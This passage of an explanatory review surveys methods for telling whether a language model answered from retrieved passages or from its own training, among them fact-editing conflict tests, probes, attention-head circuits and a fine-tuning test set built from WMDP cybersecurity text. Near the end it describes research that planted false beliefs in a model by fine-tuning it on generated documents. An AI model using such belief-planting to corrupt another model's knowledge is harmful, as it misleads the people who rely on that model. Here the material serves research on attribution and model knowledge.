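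The first conclusion holds only if the probe is accurate on cases unlike any it was trained on. In its training data, whenever the name was in the passage, the model had failed to recall it. Here the model can recall the answer, and the passage also contains it. Brink and colleagues cite evidence that models process recalled knowledge and knowledge from the context in largely separate circuits, which makes it more plausible that a probe could still distinguish them. But a rule that checks for the answer's words in the prompt would attribute nearly all these answers to the context, and the decoys suggest that the probe partly follows such a rule.

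The model may also have used both sources for the same answer, and the probe has no label for that case. Making either source unavailable can't show whether it did, because that would change the question.

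## Test sets that edit a fact and see which version the model repeats

Researchers can also keep both sources available and make them disagree. If a model learned one value in training and the passage gives another, the value in the model's answer shows which source it followed.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, introduced this method. They took a passage stating that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917, changed "Germany" to "Taiwan", and asked whom the US fought in the First World War. The model still answered Germany. From the questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage, they calculated how often it went back to its memory, the *memorization ratio*:

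$$\text{ratio} = \frac{f_{\text{old}}}{f_{\text{old}} + f_{\text{new}}}$$

Here $f_{\text{old}}$ is the number of answers that give the original name, and $f_{\text{new}}$ is the number that give the substitute. On questions similar to the training data, the ratio rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. Training also affected the ratio. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports ratios below 3.6% on one dataset and 8.5% on another for a model trained with several passages per question.

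Editing a fact in the passage can distinguish a model that copies the fact from one that ignores the passage, because only the copying model repeats the false value. Deleting the fact cannot distinguish them if the copying model could answer from memory instead.

### Replacing a value and asking again

Abbas, Zia and Windridge applied this idea to cited claims in *Cited but Unused*. A model first answers a question using five retrieved passages. A program then finds a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages. It replaces that number throughout the passages with a false one and asks the question again. The label is "context" if the model repeats the new value and "memory" if it gives the old one. The program skips values that also appear in the question, because the model could get them from there.

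One question was when Apple made the first iPhone. The edited passages gave the year as 1967, and Qwen2.5-7B answered June 29, 1967, and cited two of them, so the label is "context". Another question was when the Seljuk Empire began and ended. The edited passages gave 1866, but the model answered that it began in 1037, so the label is "memory". The model cited two passages for this answer, although none of the passages still contained that date.

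The iPhone answer is absurd, but it comes from the passages, so *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) would count it as faithful. That benchmark rewards models for following a passage even if it states that wood is magnetic. "Faithful" has a different meaning when applied to attribution methods.

Abbas and colleagues ran the test on 800 questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for answers of a few sentences. They used five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one version of Llama. Depending on the model, between 542 and 613 answers contained a number the researchers could edit. The table shows the results for the claims that received a label.

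| Model | Claims from memory | Share | Memory claims with a citation | Context claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

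The share tends to rise with size among the Qwen models, although the differences between the three largest are within the margin of error. Llama-3.1-8B has nearly twice the share of Qwen2.5-7B, a model of about the same size. The share for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 5.4% with no worked examples in the prompt to 12.6% with four. Varying the number of passages from one to ten made no clear difference.

The four larger models cited passages for their memory claims about as often as for their other claims. This fits van Dort and Heuss's finding that the decision to cite in Llama-3.1-8B depended heavily on whether the document and the question named the same thing. The edited passages about the Seljuk Empire still name it, so a model that cites this way would still cite them.

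### Errors in the labels

The published shares have been corrected. Abbas and colleagues at first edited the text of the passages but not their titles, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029. A model that answered 2016 could have read it in the title, but the program would have labelled the answer as memory.

The problem came to light when people judged a sample of answers without seeing the labels. They disagreed with the program on 18 of 97 cases, and 15 of these had the same cause. In the early results, between 31% and 95% of the supposed memory claims still had the true value visible in a title or in the question. These are the shares before and after the correction:

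| Model and dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ASQA | 12.4% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ASQA | 18.7% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ASQA | 22.3% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ELI5 | 14.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QAMPARI | 16.2% | 2.4% |

The error had produced much of the similarity in the early figures across datasets. Abbas and colleagues had first taken that similarity as a sign of a stable result. The corrected figures for ELI5 and QAMPARI are based on only four and three memory claims, respectively.

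Clues to the original answer can also survive outside the title. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2023) gives the example of a sentence about the US capital that still mentions the Washington Monument after "London" has replaced "Washington D.C." ChatGPT answered Washington anyway. A model could infer the original answer from such a clue without having remembered it. When Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT write new passages supporting the false answer, models followed them much more readily. The experiment can't separate the effect of removing clues from the effect of the new passages being more convincing.

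Some errors come from treating numbers as strings of characters. The program once found "1982" inside "1982–83", and it could take "000" out of "4,000". It also treats a number as a year only if it is between 1600 and 2029 and scales any other number up or down, so it gave the Seljuk Empire a start date of 1866. These problems affect 25 of the labelled claims for Qwen2.5-7B, and excluding those claims lowers the model's share only from 8.2% to 8.0%.

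Missing labels could matter more. Between 19% and 24% of the answers with an editable number received no label, mostly because the second answer contained neither value. For Qwen2.5-14B, about 125 of 545 answers have no label. The share from memory would be 10% if all of these drew on the context and 33% if they all drew on memory. Neither extreme is likely, but the reported margin of error, from 10.4% to 16.9%, doesn't include this uncertainty.

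### Answers that repeat the false value and dispute it

In 140 cases, about a quarter of its answers, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false value, the true value and an objection to the source, a combination the test's design had not allowed for. For example, asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired and given passages with the date 2029, it repeated 2029 with two citations and then added that the date might be an error. Llama-3.1-8B gave this kind of answer five times, Qwen2.5-7B once and the smaller models never.

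Abbas and colleagues label these answers "context" because they assert the new value. Excluding them would raise Qwen2.5-14B's share of answers from memory from 13.3% to 20.0%, and counting them all as memory would raise it to 47%. This choice affects the model's result more than any of the string errors, and there is a case for each option. An answer that gives both dates has clearly used both sources, but a label with two values cannot record that.

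This was also the main point on which people disagreed with the corrected labels. Three graduate students judged 120 answers from Qwen2.5-14B. When they reached a majority verdict, it matched the label 82.8% of the time (kappa 0.658). The students agreed with each other somewhat less (kappas from 0.49 to 0.60). In 18 of the 20 mismatches, the label was "context" and the majority chose "memory". In 15 of those 18, the model had followed the passage while objecting to it.

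A kappa of 0.658 indicates reasonable agreement about how to read an answer. It is not direct evidence of what happened inside the model, because the students saw only the question, the passages and the answer. They could find the mistake with the titles because the year was visible in the title, but they had no way to see whether the model had recalled a date.

### Larger edits produce more memory claims

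Abbas and colleagues normally moved a year by 18 to 40 years. They repeated the test on two models with smaller and larger changes.

| Change to the year | Qwen2.5-7B, from memory | Qwen2.5-14B, from memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

Every row uses the same questions and original passages. If the label recorded only where the first answer came from, the size of a later edit would not change it.

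Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) found the same pattern in *ClashEval*, using over 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug doses and sports records. In one case, the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg when it had no document. It answered 45 mg when an edited page gave that dose, but went back to 20 mg when the page gave 300 mg. Across the dataset, models followed a page less often the further its value was from their own answer, and less often when they had given their own answer a high probability.

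A model has to read an implausible value to reject it, and rejecting it is often good judgement. So Abbas and colleagues describe their measure as "resistance to contradicting evidence" more than provenance in general. They regard the smallest edits as the closest to a test of provenance, so 4.6% and 8.5% are the better estimates for these two models. By the same reasoning, the Seljuk answer is a weak example of a memory claim, because the edit moved the date by 829 years.

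Small edits also have a drawback, because a model with a vague memory of a date might produce a nearby year by itself, so the new value would not prove that it had used the passage. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, avoid this by choosing substitutes to which the model assigns the lowest probability, such as Japan for Elvis Presley's citizenship. An answer of "Japan" then almost certainly came from the prompt. But the model is also most likely to reject substitutes this implausible, so an answer of "the USA" is less informative.

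### Ten scores compared on the same claims

Asking every question twice is slow, so Abbas and colleagues tested whether cheaper scores could predict the labels. Some of these compare the model with and without its context. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) defines one for a sentence $y$ as the average gain in log-probability per token:

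$$\text{gap}(y) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \frac{p(y_t \mid C, y_{<t})}{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the sentence, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, and $C$ is the context, which is missing from the lower probability. A small gap means that the model could have written the sentence almost as easily without the context, which points to memory. *ConSens* (2025) makes a similar comparison using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, and leaves out words that already appear in the question. It converts the result $r$, which depends on the ratio of the two perplexities, to a score that cannot exceed 1:

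$$\text{ConSens} = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-r}} - 1$$

Averaging over a sentence dilutes the effect of a passage on a single fact. Suppose a passage raises the probability of a date from 0.02 to 0.95 in one case, and from 0.80 to 0.95 in another where the model had already learned the date in training. The date's log-probability rises by 3.9 in the first case and 0.17 in the second. In a twelve-token sentence, the date contributes only 0.32 and 0.014 to the average, and the wording of the rest of the sentence can easily cause differences of that size.

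Abbas and colleagues therefore look only at the disputed value. Their own score is the change in *entropy*, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Another score at the same position is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares the whole distribution with the context, $P$, to the one without it, $Q$:

$$\text{JSD}(P \parallel Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \parallel M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \parallel M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

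KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The JSD is zero when the context changes nothing.

The table gives each score's AUROC for telling memory claims from context claims.

| What the score measures | Score | Mean over six models | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the context on the disputed value | Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.79 | 0.76 |
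| | Change in entropy | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Effect of the context on the sentence | ConSens | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| | Log-probability gap | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Effect of removing or isolating passages | Sufficiency | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| | Leave-one-out, sum | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| | Leave-one-out, largest | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| | Necessity | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Support or preference | Entailment | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| | TrustMargin, a likelihood margin | 0.46 | 0.51 |

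The smallest model has only six memory claims, so its results are unreliable. Without that model, the two best means fall to 0.77, still well ahead of the rest. Abbas and colleagues reimplemented the quantities behind these methods rather than running the published systems. In a separate test, they ran ContextCite itself on Qwen2.5-7B, with 64 ablations per claim. Its AUROC was 0.507, indistinguishable from guessing.

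That result shows that ContextCite's scores give no useful warning that a claim came from memory. It doesn't show that ContextCite ranks the passages wrongly, because the edit changes a value in every passage at once. The label therefore separates the context as a whole from memory but doesn't identify which passage mattered. Unlike an edit, a deletion doesn't add a value that conflicts with the old one.

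Entailment models did no better than guessing. Abbas and colleagues argue that this happens because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it has written. That is a good reason to expect failure in ordinary use, where the passages usually agree with the model's memory, but it can't be the whole explanation here, because the edit had removed the remembered value from every passage. On Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the claimed value for none of the 35 memory claims and for 96.5% of the cited context claims. The entailment model still gave the memory claims higher support on average, 0.33 against 0.21, so it also failed to detect that the numbers were different.

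### What the model knew and what it used

The best scores depend on what the model would have written without the context. Scores based only on its output with the context were close to guessing on five of the six models. Abbas and colleagues point out that a supporting passage makes the model confident of the value whether or not the model had already learned it. They did not test methods that read hidden states, such as the probe that Brink and colleagues trained, so those states might still contain the information.

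However, a model that has learned a value doesn't necessarily use that knowledge when it answers. Abbas and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B the same questions without context and divided the claims by whether the model could produce the value.

| Could the model produce the value alone? | Claims | Followed the edit | Repeated the old value | AUROC of the entropy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 220 | 191 | 29 | 0.651 |
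| No | 205 | 199 | 6 | 0.812 |

Most of the memory claims are in the first row, but the model followed the passages on 87% of the claims it could have made from memory. A detector that only checked whether the model could give the value from memory would flag all 220 of these claims, 191 of them wrongly, and would still have an AUROC of about 0.67 over the whole set. The entropy score's AUROC is 0.776 over the whole set but falls to 0.651 on these 220 claims, where a detector has to tell whether the model actually used its memory.

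The six claims in the last row are odd because they supposedly came from memory, yet the model had failed to recall the value. The recall test may have missed a value the model had stored, which Calderon and colleagues showed can happen, or the edited passages may have contained other clues to the old date. Six cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

### Why flagging claims does not pay

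Even a fairly good ranking can produce bad warnings when the thing it looks for is rare. For Qwen2.5-7B there are about eleven context claims for every memory claim. Suppose that a system flags the most suspicious claims as coming from memory. Let $P$ be the share of flags that are right, and suppose that missing a memory claim does $c$ times as much harm as a false flag. Each correct flag saves $c$ and each false one costs 1, so the average gain per flag is

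$$cP - (1 - P) = P(1 + c) - 1$$

This is positive only if $P > 1/(1 + c)$. When the two errors are equally bad, more than half of the flags have to be right. The highest share of correct flags for any of the six models was 45%, for Qwen2.5-14B. At that rate, 45 of every 100 flags would correct a claim and 55 would mislabel one, which is worse than flagging nothing.

A false flag may do less harm than a missed memory claim, since it only sends a reader to check a sound citation. If a missed memory claim is three times as harmful, a quarter of the flags have to be right for flagging to be worthwhile, and flagging reduces the total harm for Qwen2.5-14B by 32%. For the other five models, the reduction is at most 7.4%, and for three of them it is zero.

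These figures also apply only when the detector is given the number to examine. In practice it would have to check every number in the answer, about four on average. When Abbas and colleagues checked every number for Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

### Whether the edit changes what it is meant to measure

Brink and colleagues object to all labels of this kind. They argue that a contradiction shows how a model resolves a conflict, which may differ from how it answers when its sources agree. The objection is easiest to assess with four imaginary models that have all learned the fact in training and answer correctly when given the original passage.

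| How the model answers with the original passage | How it handles a contradiction | Answer after the edit | Label | Is the label right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the passage | Keeps copying | New value | Context | Yes |
| Uses memory | Keeps using memory | Old value | Memory | Yes |
| Copies the passage | Rejects values it knows to be false | Old value | Memory | No |
| Uses memory | Defers to the passage | New value | Context | No |

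The last two models are plausible. People often rely on a document until it contains an obvious mistake, or answer from memory until a document corrects them. Memory claims rise with larger edits, which suggests that some models behave like the one in the third row. Some of the 191 known values on which Qwen2.5-7B followed the edit may belong in the fourth row, but the test can't identify which.

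Instructions can also change how a model handles a contradiction. Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, gave models the same questions and false passages under different prompts. One prompt told the model to use both sources and, if they conflicted, to give the answer it believed correct. Another told it to check that the passage was reliable and then answer from it or decline. On 1,827 questions about events before the models' knowledge cutoffs, the second prompt raised the share of false answers from 33.9% to 87.0% for o4-mini and from 42.7% to 74.8% for GPT-5.1. With o4-mini, 976 answers switched to the false value and six switched away from it.

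The models had the same stored knowledge under both prompts, so a low rate of memory claims doesn't show that a model has little stored knowledge. This is strong evidence that the labels depend on the rule for settling conflicts. The labels may still describe the source correctly, because a prompt that favours the passage could also make a model rely on it more when nothing conflicts. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need a measure of source use that works without a conflict.

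Brink and colleagues offer their probe as such a measure. They trained it on examples in which only one source was available, then tested it on conflict labels made with Tighidet and colleagues' method. It predicted these labels better than a probe trained on conflicts, with a macro-F1 of 0.77 versus 0.64 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.81 versus 0.75 on Mistral-7B, and 0.79 versus 0.76 on Qwen2.5-7B.

A probe trained without conflicts predicts conflict labels well, so conflict labels and provenance labels seem to share something. But what they share could be whether the answer's words appear in the prompt. In the conflict data, an answer that follows the edit always repeats a word from the prompt, while an answer from memory usually does not. The decoy passages suggested that the probe partly relies on this cue.

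On facts that a model could take from either source, the probe attributed 87.1% of the answers to the context. The editing test gives almost the same figure for Qwen2.5-7B, 191 of 220 (86.8%). The agreement is mildly encouraging because the editing test creates a conflict between the sources and the probe doesn't. But the questions were different, and both methods may be biased towards the context, the editing test because models defer to a contradicting passage and the probe because it matches words.

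The objection doesn't matter for some purposes. A company that wants to know whether an out-of-date manual would lead its assistant to give a wrong answer should edit the manual and then question the assistant, because the company needs to know how the model resolves a conflict.

### An attention head that finds the passage either way

Looking inside the model might show whether it used the context or its memory, without relying on which of two values it repeats. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) searched for the parts of a model that produce an answer from the context and the parts that produce one from memory. They tested Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3 on 1,000 questions with edited passages. They replaced each part's output with its output on an unrelated prompt and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

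The two sets of parts overlapped little. When the answer came from the context, about ten attention heads accounted for nearly all of the effect, while answers from memory depended on more than thirty. Answers from memory also depended more consistently on the *MLP layers*, which process each token's state separately.

One of the context heads concentrated its attention on the answer's position in the passage. Basu and colleagues used this to build an attribution method, AttnAttrib. It uses the head's attention as the model generates text, so it needs no extra runs. It identified the marked source text better than the baselines they tried, including asking the model for its source.

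The same head pointed to the answer's position even when the model answered from memory. In those cases, an attribution based on the head would direct a reader to a passage that hadn't supplied the answer. The head seems to indicate where a passage would answer the question, and other parts of the model determine whether the passage's contents reach the output.

To make the models answer from memory, Basu and colleagues replaced the answer with a dash, as in a passage that places the mountain Vinson Massif "in —". The passage offered no rival fact, so the test resembles AttriWiki's deleted names more than the edited dates in *Cited but Unused*. It shows that the head can point to a gap where an answer should be, but it didn't test what the head does when a model reads a false date and rejects it.

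Basu and colleagues also multiplied the strongest attention to the passage by ten, before normalisation, in the three most important context layers. They report that this made the model answer from the passage in 92% of the memory cases. So a head's effect on the output can change while it still points to the same place, and a method that uses only where the head points would give the same attribution before and after the change.

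## Test sets that control what the model was trained on

A researcher who edits a date in a passage still has to find out whether the model knew the original date, and recall tests are unreliable for this. Another approach is to fine-tune the model (train it further) on one set of texts and withhold another, so that the researcher has a record of which texts it saw. A context can then mix texts from both sets that don't contradict each other, and every segment has a provenance label showing which set it came from.

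Trinh and colleagues built a test set of this kind, WMDP-Cyber++, and use it to test whether attribution scores can separate segments a model trained on from segments it did not train on.

### Building the contexts

The questions come from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of multiple-choice questions for testing whether a model has hazardous knowledge and whether attempts to make it unlearn that knowledge have worked. For the cybersecurity questions, *The WMDP Benchmark* also provides two collections of text gathered by keyword search from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The "forget" collection covers offensive security, which a model is supposed to unlearn, and the "retain" collection covers ordinary computing subjects, such as databases and operating systems.

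Trinh and colleagues fine-tune models on the retain collection and withhold the forget collection. They use LoRA, a technique that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains small matrices alongside them. They then build a context for each question in four steps:

1. They cut both collections into passages of 500 tokens, with an overlap of 50.
2. They search each collection for the ten passages most similar to the question and its correct answer.
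3. GPT-4o scores these passages from 0 to 10, and the top three from each collection go into the context.
4. They shuffle the six passages, and GPT-4o joins them into one document. It may add transitions but no new facts, and markers show which passage each part came from.

Segments from the retain collection get the label "in-weight", and segments from the forget collection get the label "in-context". The finished set has 1,987 questions, with three segments of each kind per question.

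The third step treats the two collections differently. For retain passages, GPT-4o rates how relevant each passage is to the question. For forget passages, it is also given the correct answer and rates how well each passage supports it. The in-context segments may therefore support the answers better for a reason unrelated to the model's training. There is also no minimum score, so some contexts may have six segments that all lack the answer.

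### Checking that the models learned

To check that fine-tuning had worked, Trinh and colleagues measured accuracy without context. It rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B. Guessing among four options would give 25%.

It is not clear what the models learned in training. They reached 96.8% on questions about cybersecurity, which would be surprising if they had trained only on text about databases and operating systems. The paper describes the training set as the retain collection, but its definition of the scored questions also takes the questions and their answers from the training set. If the questions were in the training data, the models could have memorised the answers without learning much from the passages labelled in-weight. Asking the fine-tuned models about facts stated in those passages would test more directly whether they had learned them.

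The test of source labels uses only the questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly without context and the original model gets wrong. If the accuracies above cover all 1,987 questions, this leaves about 680 to 1,150 questions for Llama-3-8B and about 850 to 920 for Qwen3-8B. Some questions will qualify by luck. When both versions of a model guess independently, the original is wrong and the fine-tuned one is right 19% of the time (0.75 × 0.25).

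### Turning scores into labels

Attribution methods give each segment a numerical score, so Trinh and colleagues had to add rules that convert each score into a label. They reason that if a relevant segment hardly affects the answer, the model probably already knew its content.

For ContextCite and TracLLM, the rule uses a no-context baseline $p_\emptyset$, a number from 0 to 1 for how well the fine-tuned model can produce the answer without any context. It compares two quantities for each segment, where $s_i$ is the attribution score:

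$$c_i = \frac{\max(s_i, 0)}{\max_j s_j}, \qquad w_i = p_\emptyset\,(1 - c_i)$$

Here $c_i$ is the segment's score relative to the highest score in that context, and $w_i$ is large when the model can answer without the context and the segment adds little. The label is "in-context" if $c_i$ is positive and at least as large as $w_i$. The segment's score must therefore be at least $p_\emptyset/(1 + p_\emptyset)$ of the highest score, a cut-off that is never more than half.

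For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, the rule sets negative scores to zero and calculates each segment's share of the total. It labels a segment "in-context" if its share is at least the average, which is one sixth (about 0.17) for six segments. Under either rule, every segment gets the label "in-weight" if no score in the context is positive.

Here are both rules applied to the same invented scores, with $p_\emptyset = 0.9$:

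| Segment | True label | Score | $c_i$ | $w_i$ | Label from baseline rule | Share | Label from share rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | In-weight | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | In-context | 0.43 | In-context |
| B | In-context | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.36 | In-context | 0.26 | In-context |
| C | In-context | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.50 | In-weight | 0.20 | In-context |
| D | In-weight | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.72 | In-weight | 0.09 | In-weight |
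| E | In-context | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.86 | In-weight | 0.02 | In-weight |
| F | In-weight | −0.2 | 0.00 | 0.90 | In-weight | 0.00 | In-weight |

The baseline rule gets three labels right (B, D and F), and the share rule gets four, because it also gets C right.

*Source separation precision* (SSP) is the share of correct labels over all the scored questions. If $R$ is the set of those questions, $k_i$ the number of segments for question $i$, $\ell_{ij}$ the true label of segment $j$ and $\hat\ell_{ij}$ the predicted one, then

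$$\text{SSP} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} \sum_{j=1}^{k_i} \mathbf{1}[\hat\ell_{ij} = \ell_{ij}]}{\sum_{i \in R} k_i}$$

In the example, the SSP is 0.50 for the baseline rule and 0.67 for the share rule.

SSP measures accuracy, despite its name. Precision is calculated for each label, "in-context" or "in-weight", as the share of segments given that label that really belong to it. If a method labelled only segment B "in-context", its precision would be 100% for "in-context" and 60% for "in-weight", and its SSP would be 0.67. The name probably comes from an earlier version of the work. A June 2026 poster, *Disentangling In-Weight and In-Context Learning for Contributive Attribution* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026), lists two measures, SSP-ICL and SSP-IW, which are both precisions.

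### Scores close to guessing

None of the four methods did appreciably better than guessing on Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-32B. The best of the twelve results was 0.52, for TokenShapley on Llama-3-8B. With this many segments, the best of twelve random guessers would score about 0.51 on average.

The conversion rules themselves could also hide information in the scores. Both rules depend only on relative size, so dividing all six scores by a thousand would not change any label. When no segment matters much, the scores are close to zero and their order may be mostly noise, but the rules still treat the largest as evidence of an in-context source. At least one segment gets that label whenever any score is positive, so the labels can almost never show that the model ignored the context.

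A low score can also mean that a segment is irrelevant, and there is no label for irrelevance. The reasoning behind the rules fits TokenShapley especially badly, because TokenShapley scores segments by nearest-neighbour matches and doesn't measure whether the model needs them.

Trinh and colleagues partly answer the objection about the rules with ROC curves, which show how well a score separates two classes at every cut-off. The area under the curve (AUROC) was about 0.5 for every method on the two 8-billion-parameter models, so a better cut-off would not have helped. A more complicated rule might still work, such as comparing a segment's scores before and after fine-tuning. The published rules use only the fine-tuned model because users would not normally have the earlier version.

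### What a faithful method would score

The labels record where a text had been before the test, and a model may or may not use a text it has seen. Suppose an attribution method were perfectly faithful, giving a high score to a segment the model read its answer from and zero to one it ignored. The conversion rules would then produce these results:

| What the model did | Score | Label from the rule | Label in the test set | Counted as |
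|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the answer in a segment it had trained on | High | In-context | In-weight | Wrong |
| Read the answer in a withheld segment | High | In-context | In-context | Right |
| Ignored a segment it had trained on | Zero | In-weight | In-weight | Right |
| Ignored a withheld segment | Zero | In-weight | In-context | Wrong |

In the first row, the model took the answer from its context, and the method correctly reported this. The test counts that report as an error because the same text was in the training data.

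The size of this problem follows from the definition of SSP. Let $a_{\text{ctx}}$ be the share of in-context segments that get the label "in-context", and $a_{\text{wt}}$ the share of in-weight segments that get it. Because there are equal numbers of each,

$$\text{SSP} = \tfrac{1}{2} a_{\text{ctx}} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a_{\text{wt}}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a_{\text{ctx}} - a_{\text{wt}})$$

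An SSP of 0.52 means that the two shares differ by four percentage points. If the model is equally likely to use a segment whether or not it was trained on it, a perfectly faithful method gives equal shares and an SSP of exactly 0.5. A result near 0.5 could therefore mean that the methods are unfaithful, or that the model was equally likely to use both kinds of segment.

The choice of questions makes the second possibility more likely. The fine-tuned model can answer all of them without context, so it may not need the in-context segments any more than the in-weight ones. Removing any of the six might change very little. Questions that the fine-tuned model can answer only with the withheld passages would be a better test, because the model would need at least one in-context segment to answer them.

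Trinh and colleagues might not see the first row of the table as a labelling mistake, because they want a method to recognise the knowledge a segment carries even if that knowledge is also in the weights. On that reading, "in-weight" means that the model already had the content, whichever copy it used. Knowing this helps in deciding which documents to supply, but the near-chance results are good evidence that these scores don't reveal it, so a low score shouldn't be taken as a sign that the model already had a passage's content. The results are much weaker evidence that the scores misdescribe how the model used the passages.

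### Models with the same facts can use them differently

Training experiments show that knowing whether a model was trained on a text can be a poor guide to whether it uses that text. In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people. They kept another 50,000 for testing, so they knew which people were in each model's training data.

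In one version of the training data, each document gave every person's details twice, in different words. Models trained on it could both recall the details from memory and read them from a context. When a passage contradicted what they had learned, they consistently followed the passage, even for facts they recalled with high confidence. Another version covered the same people, but 1% of the details in the earlier paragraphs were wrong. Models trained on that version came to rely on memory over the passage.

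The label "in-context" is no more reliable. By the end of training with 1% errors, the models gave the right detail about a person they had never seen only 31.5% of the time, even with that person's biography in the context. They had largely stopped using the context. When some people appeared in the training data far more often than others, the figure was 84.0%, apparently because the rarer people kept the models using the context.

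Later training can also reverse a model's preference. Kim and colleagues compared two larger open models before and after *instruction tuning*, which trains a model to follow users' requests. The table shows how often each model gave the remembered value and how often it gave the one in a contradicting passage.

| Model | Memory, before | Passage, before | Memory, after | Passage, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
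| Pythia-6.9B | 87% | 5% | 18% | 78% |
| Olmo-7B | 55% | 39% | 21% | 72% |

Both models were trained on the same pretraining texts before and after, so a label based on those texts would not change. These figures come from cases where sources conflict, and a model might behave differently when its sources agree. They are still strong evidence that knowing what a model was trained on is not enough to predict which source it will use.

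### Seen and withheld texts that differ in subject

In WMDP-Cyber++, the in-weight segments are about general computing and the in-context segments are about security. A program could get most of the labels right by checking the subject, without using the model. This shortcut can't explain the poor results, but it would make a good result hard to interpret.

The same problem has affected research on *membership inference*, which means deciding whether a given text was in a model's training data. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that on a fair test, a method that uses no information about the model should do no better than guessing. Many test sets fail this requirement. For example, if all the unseen texts are newer than the seen ones, a program can separate them by looking for recent dates.

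*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a more recent paper on models that make predictions from tables, controls for this by repeating the test on a "blind" model trained on entirely different data, while keeping the original labels. Any success on the blind model must come from differences between the datasets, so only the additional accuracy on the real target counts as evidence. For WMDP-Cyber++, the original model before fine-tuning could serve as the blind model. Swapping the collections would be another control, because a method that relied on subject matter would then get the labels backwards.

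The withheld texts may not be new to the models either. Both collections come from public GitHub pages, which could easily have been in the pretraining data for Llama and Qwen. The label "in-context" guarantees only that a text was absent from the fine-tuning data. Leaving out questions that the original model could answer reduces this problem, but it can miss some texts the model has already seen, because Calderon and colleagues showed that models often fail to recall facts they have stored.

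Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoid both problems in *Hubble* by controlling the first stage of training. They trained pairs of models on the same web text, adding book passages, biographies and test questions for only one model in each pair. They randomly assigned each of these texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer possible counts for smaller sets, so the texts that never appeared don't differ in kind from the others. They also removed web documents that matched the texts, so that the counts would be accurate.

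The training data of these models is known, but a model does not necessarily memorise every text it was trained on. Wei and colleagues found that models memorise a text less well when the training set is larger and the number of copies stays the same. Models could also forget texts that appeared only early in training. A test set built on these models could require evidence that a model has memorised a passage before labelling it "in-weight". The label would still not show whether the model used the memorised passage to produce a particular answer.

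### Fine-tuning as a substitute for ordinary training

Trinh and colleagues say they used fine-tuning because the companies behind most open models don't publish their training data, and fine-tuning lets researchers control what a model learns. They suggest that later work compare different fine-tuning methods and LoRA settings. How well the results carry over to ordinary knowledge depends on whether models store and use it in the same way as facts learned from fine-tuning.

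Research on false facts partly supports the substitution. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents written as if a false fact were true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts. One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The models often applied these facts in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and kept to them when a second model argued against them. The facts also tended to resemble genuine knowledge in the models' internal states.

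Facts that contradicted basic science held up less well. A model that learned a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when prompted to criticise a text about it. The task is easier for WMDP-Cyber++ in this respect, because ordinary text about computing doesn't contradict what a model has already learned. But Slocum and colleagues found that the variety of their documents was an important reason for their success, so three passes through an existing collection may not work as well.

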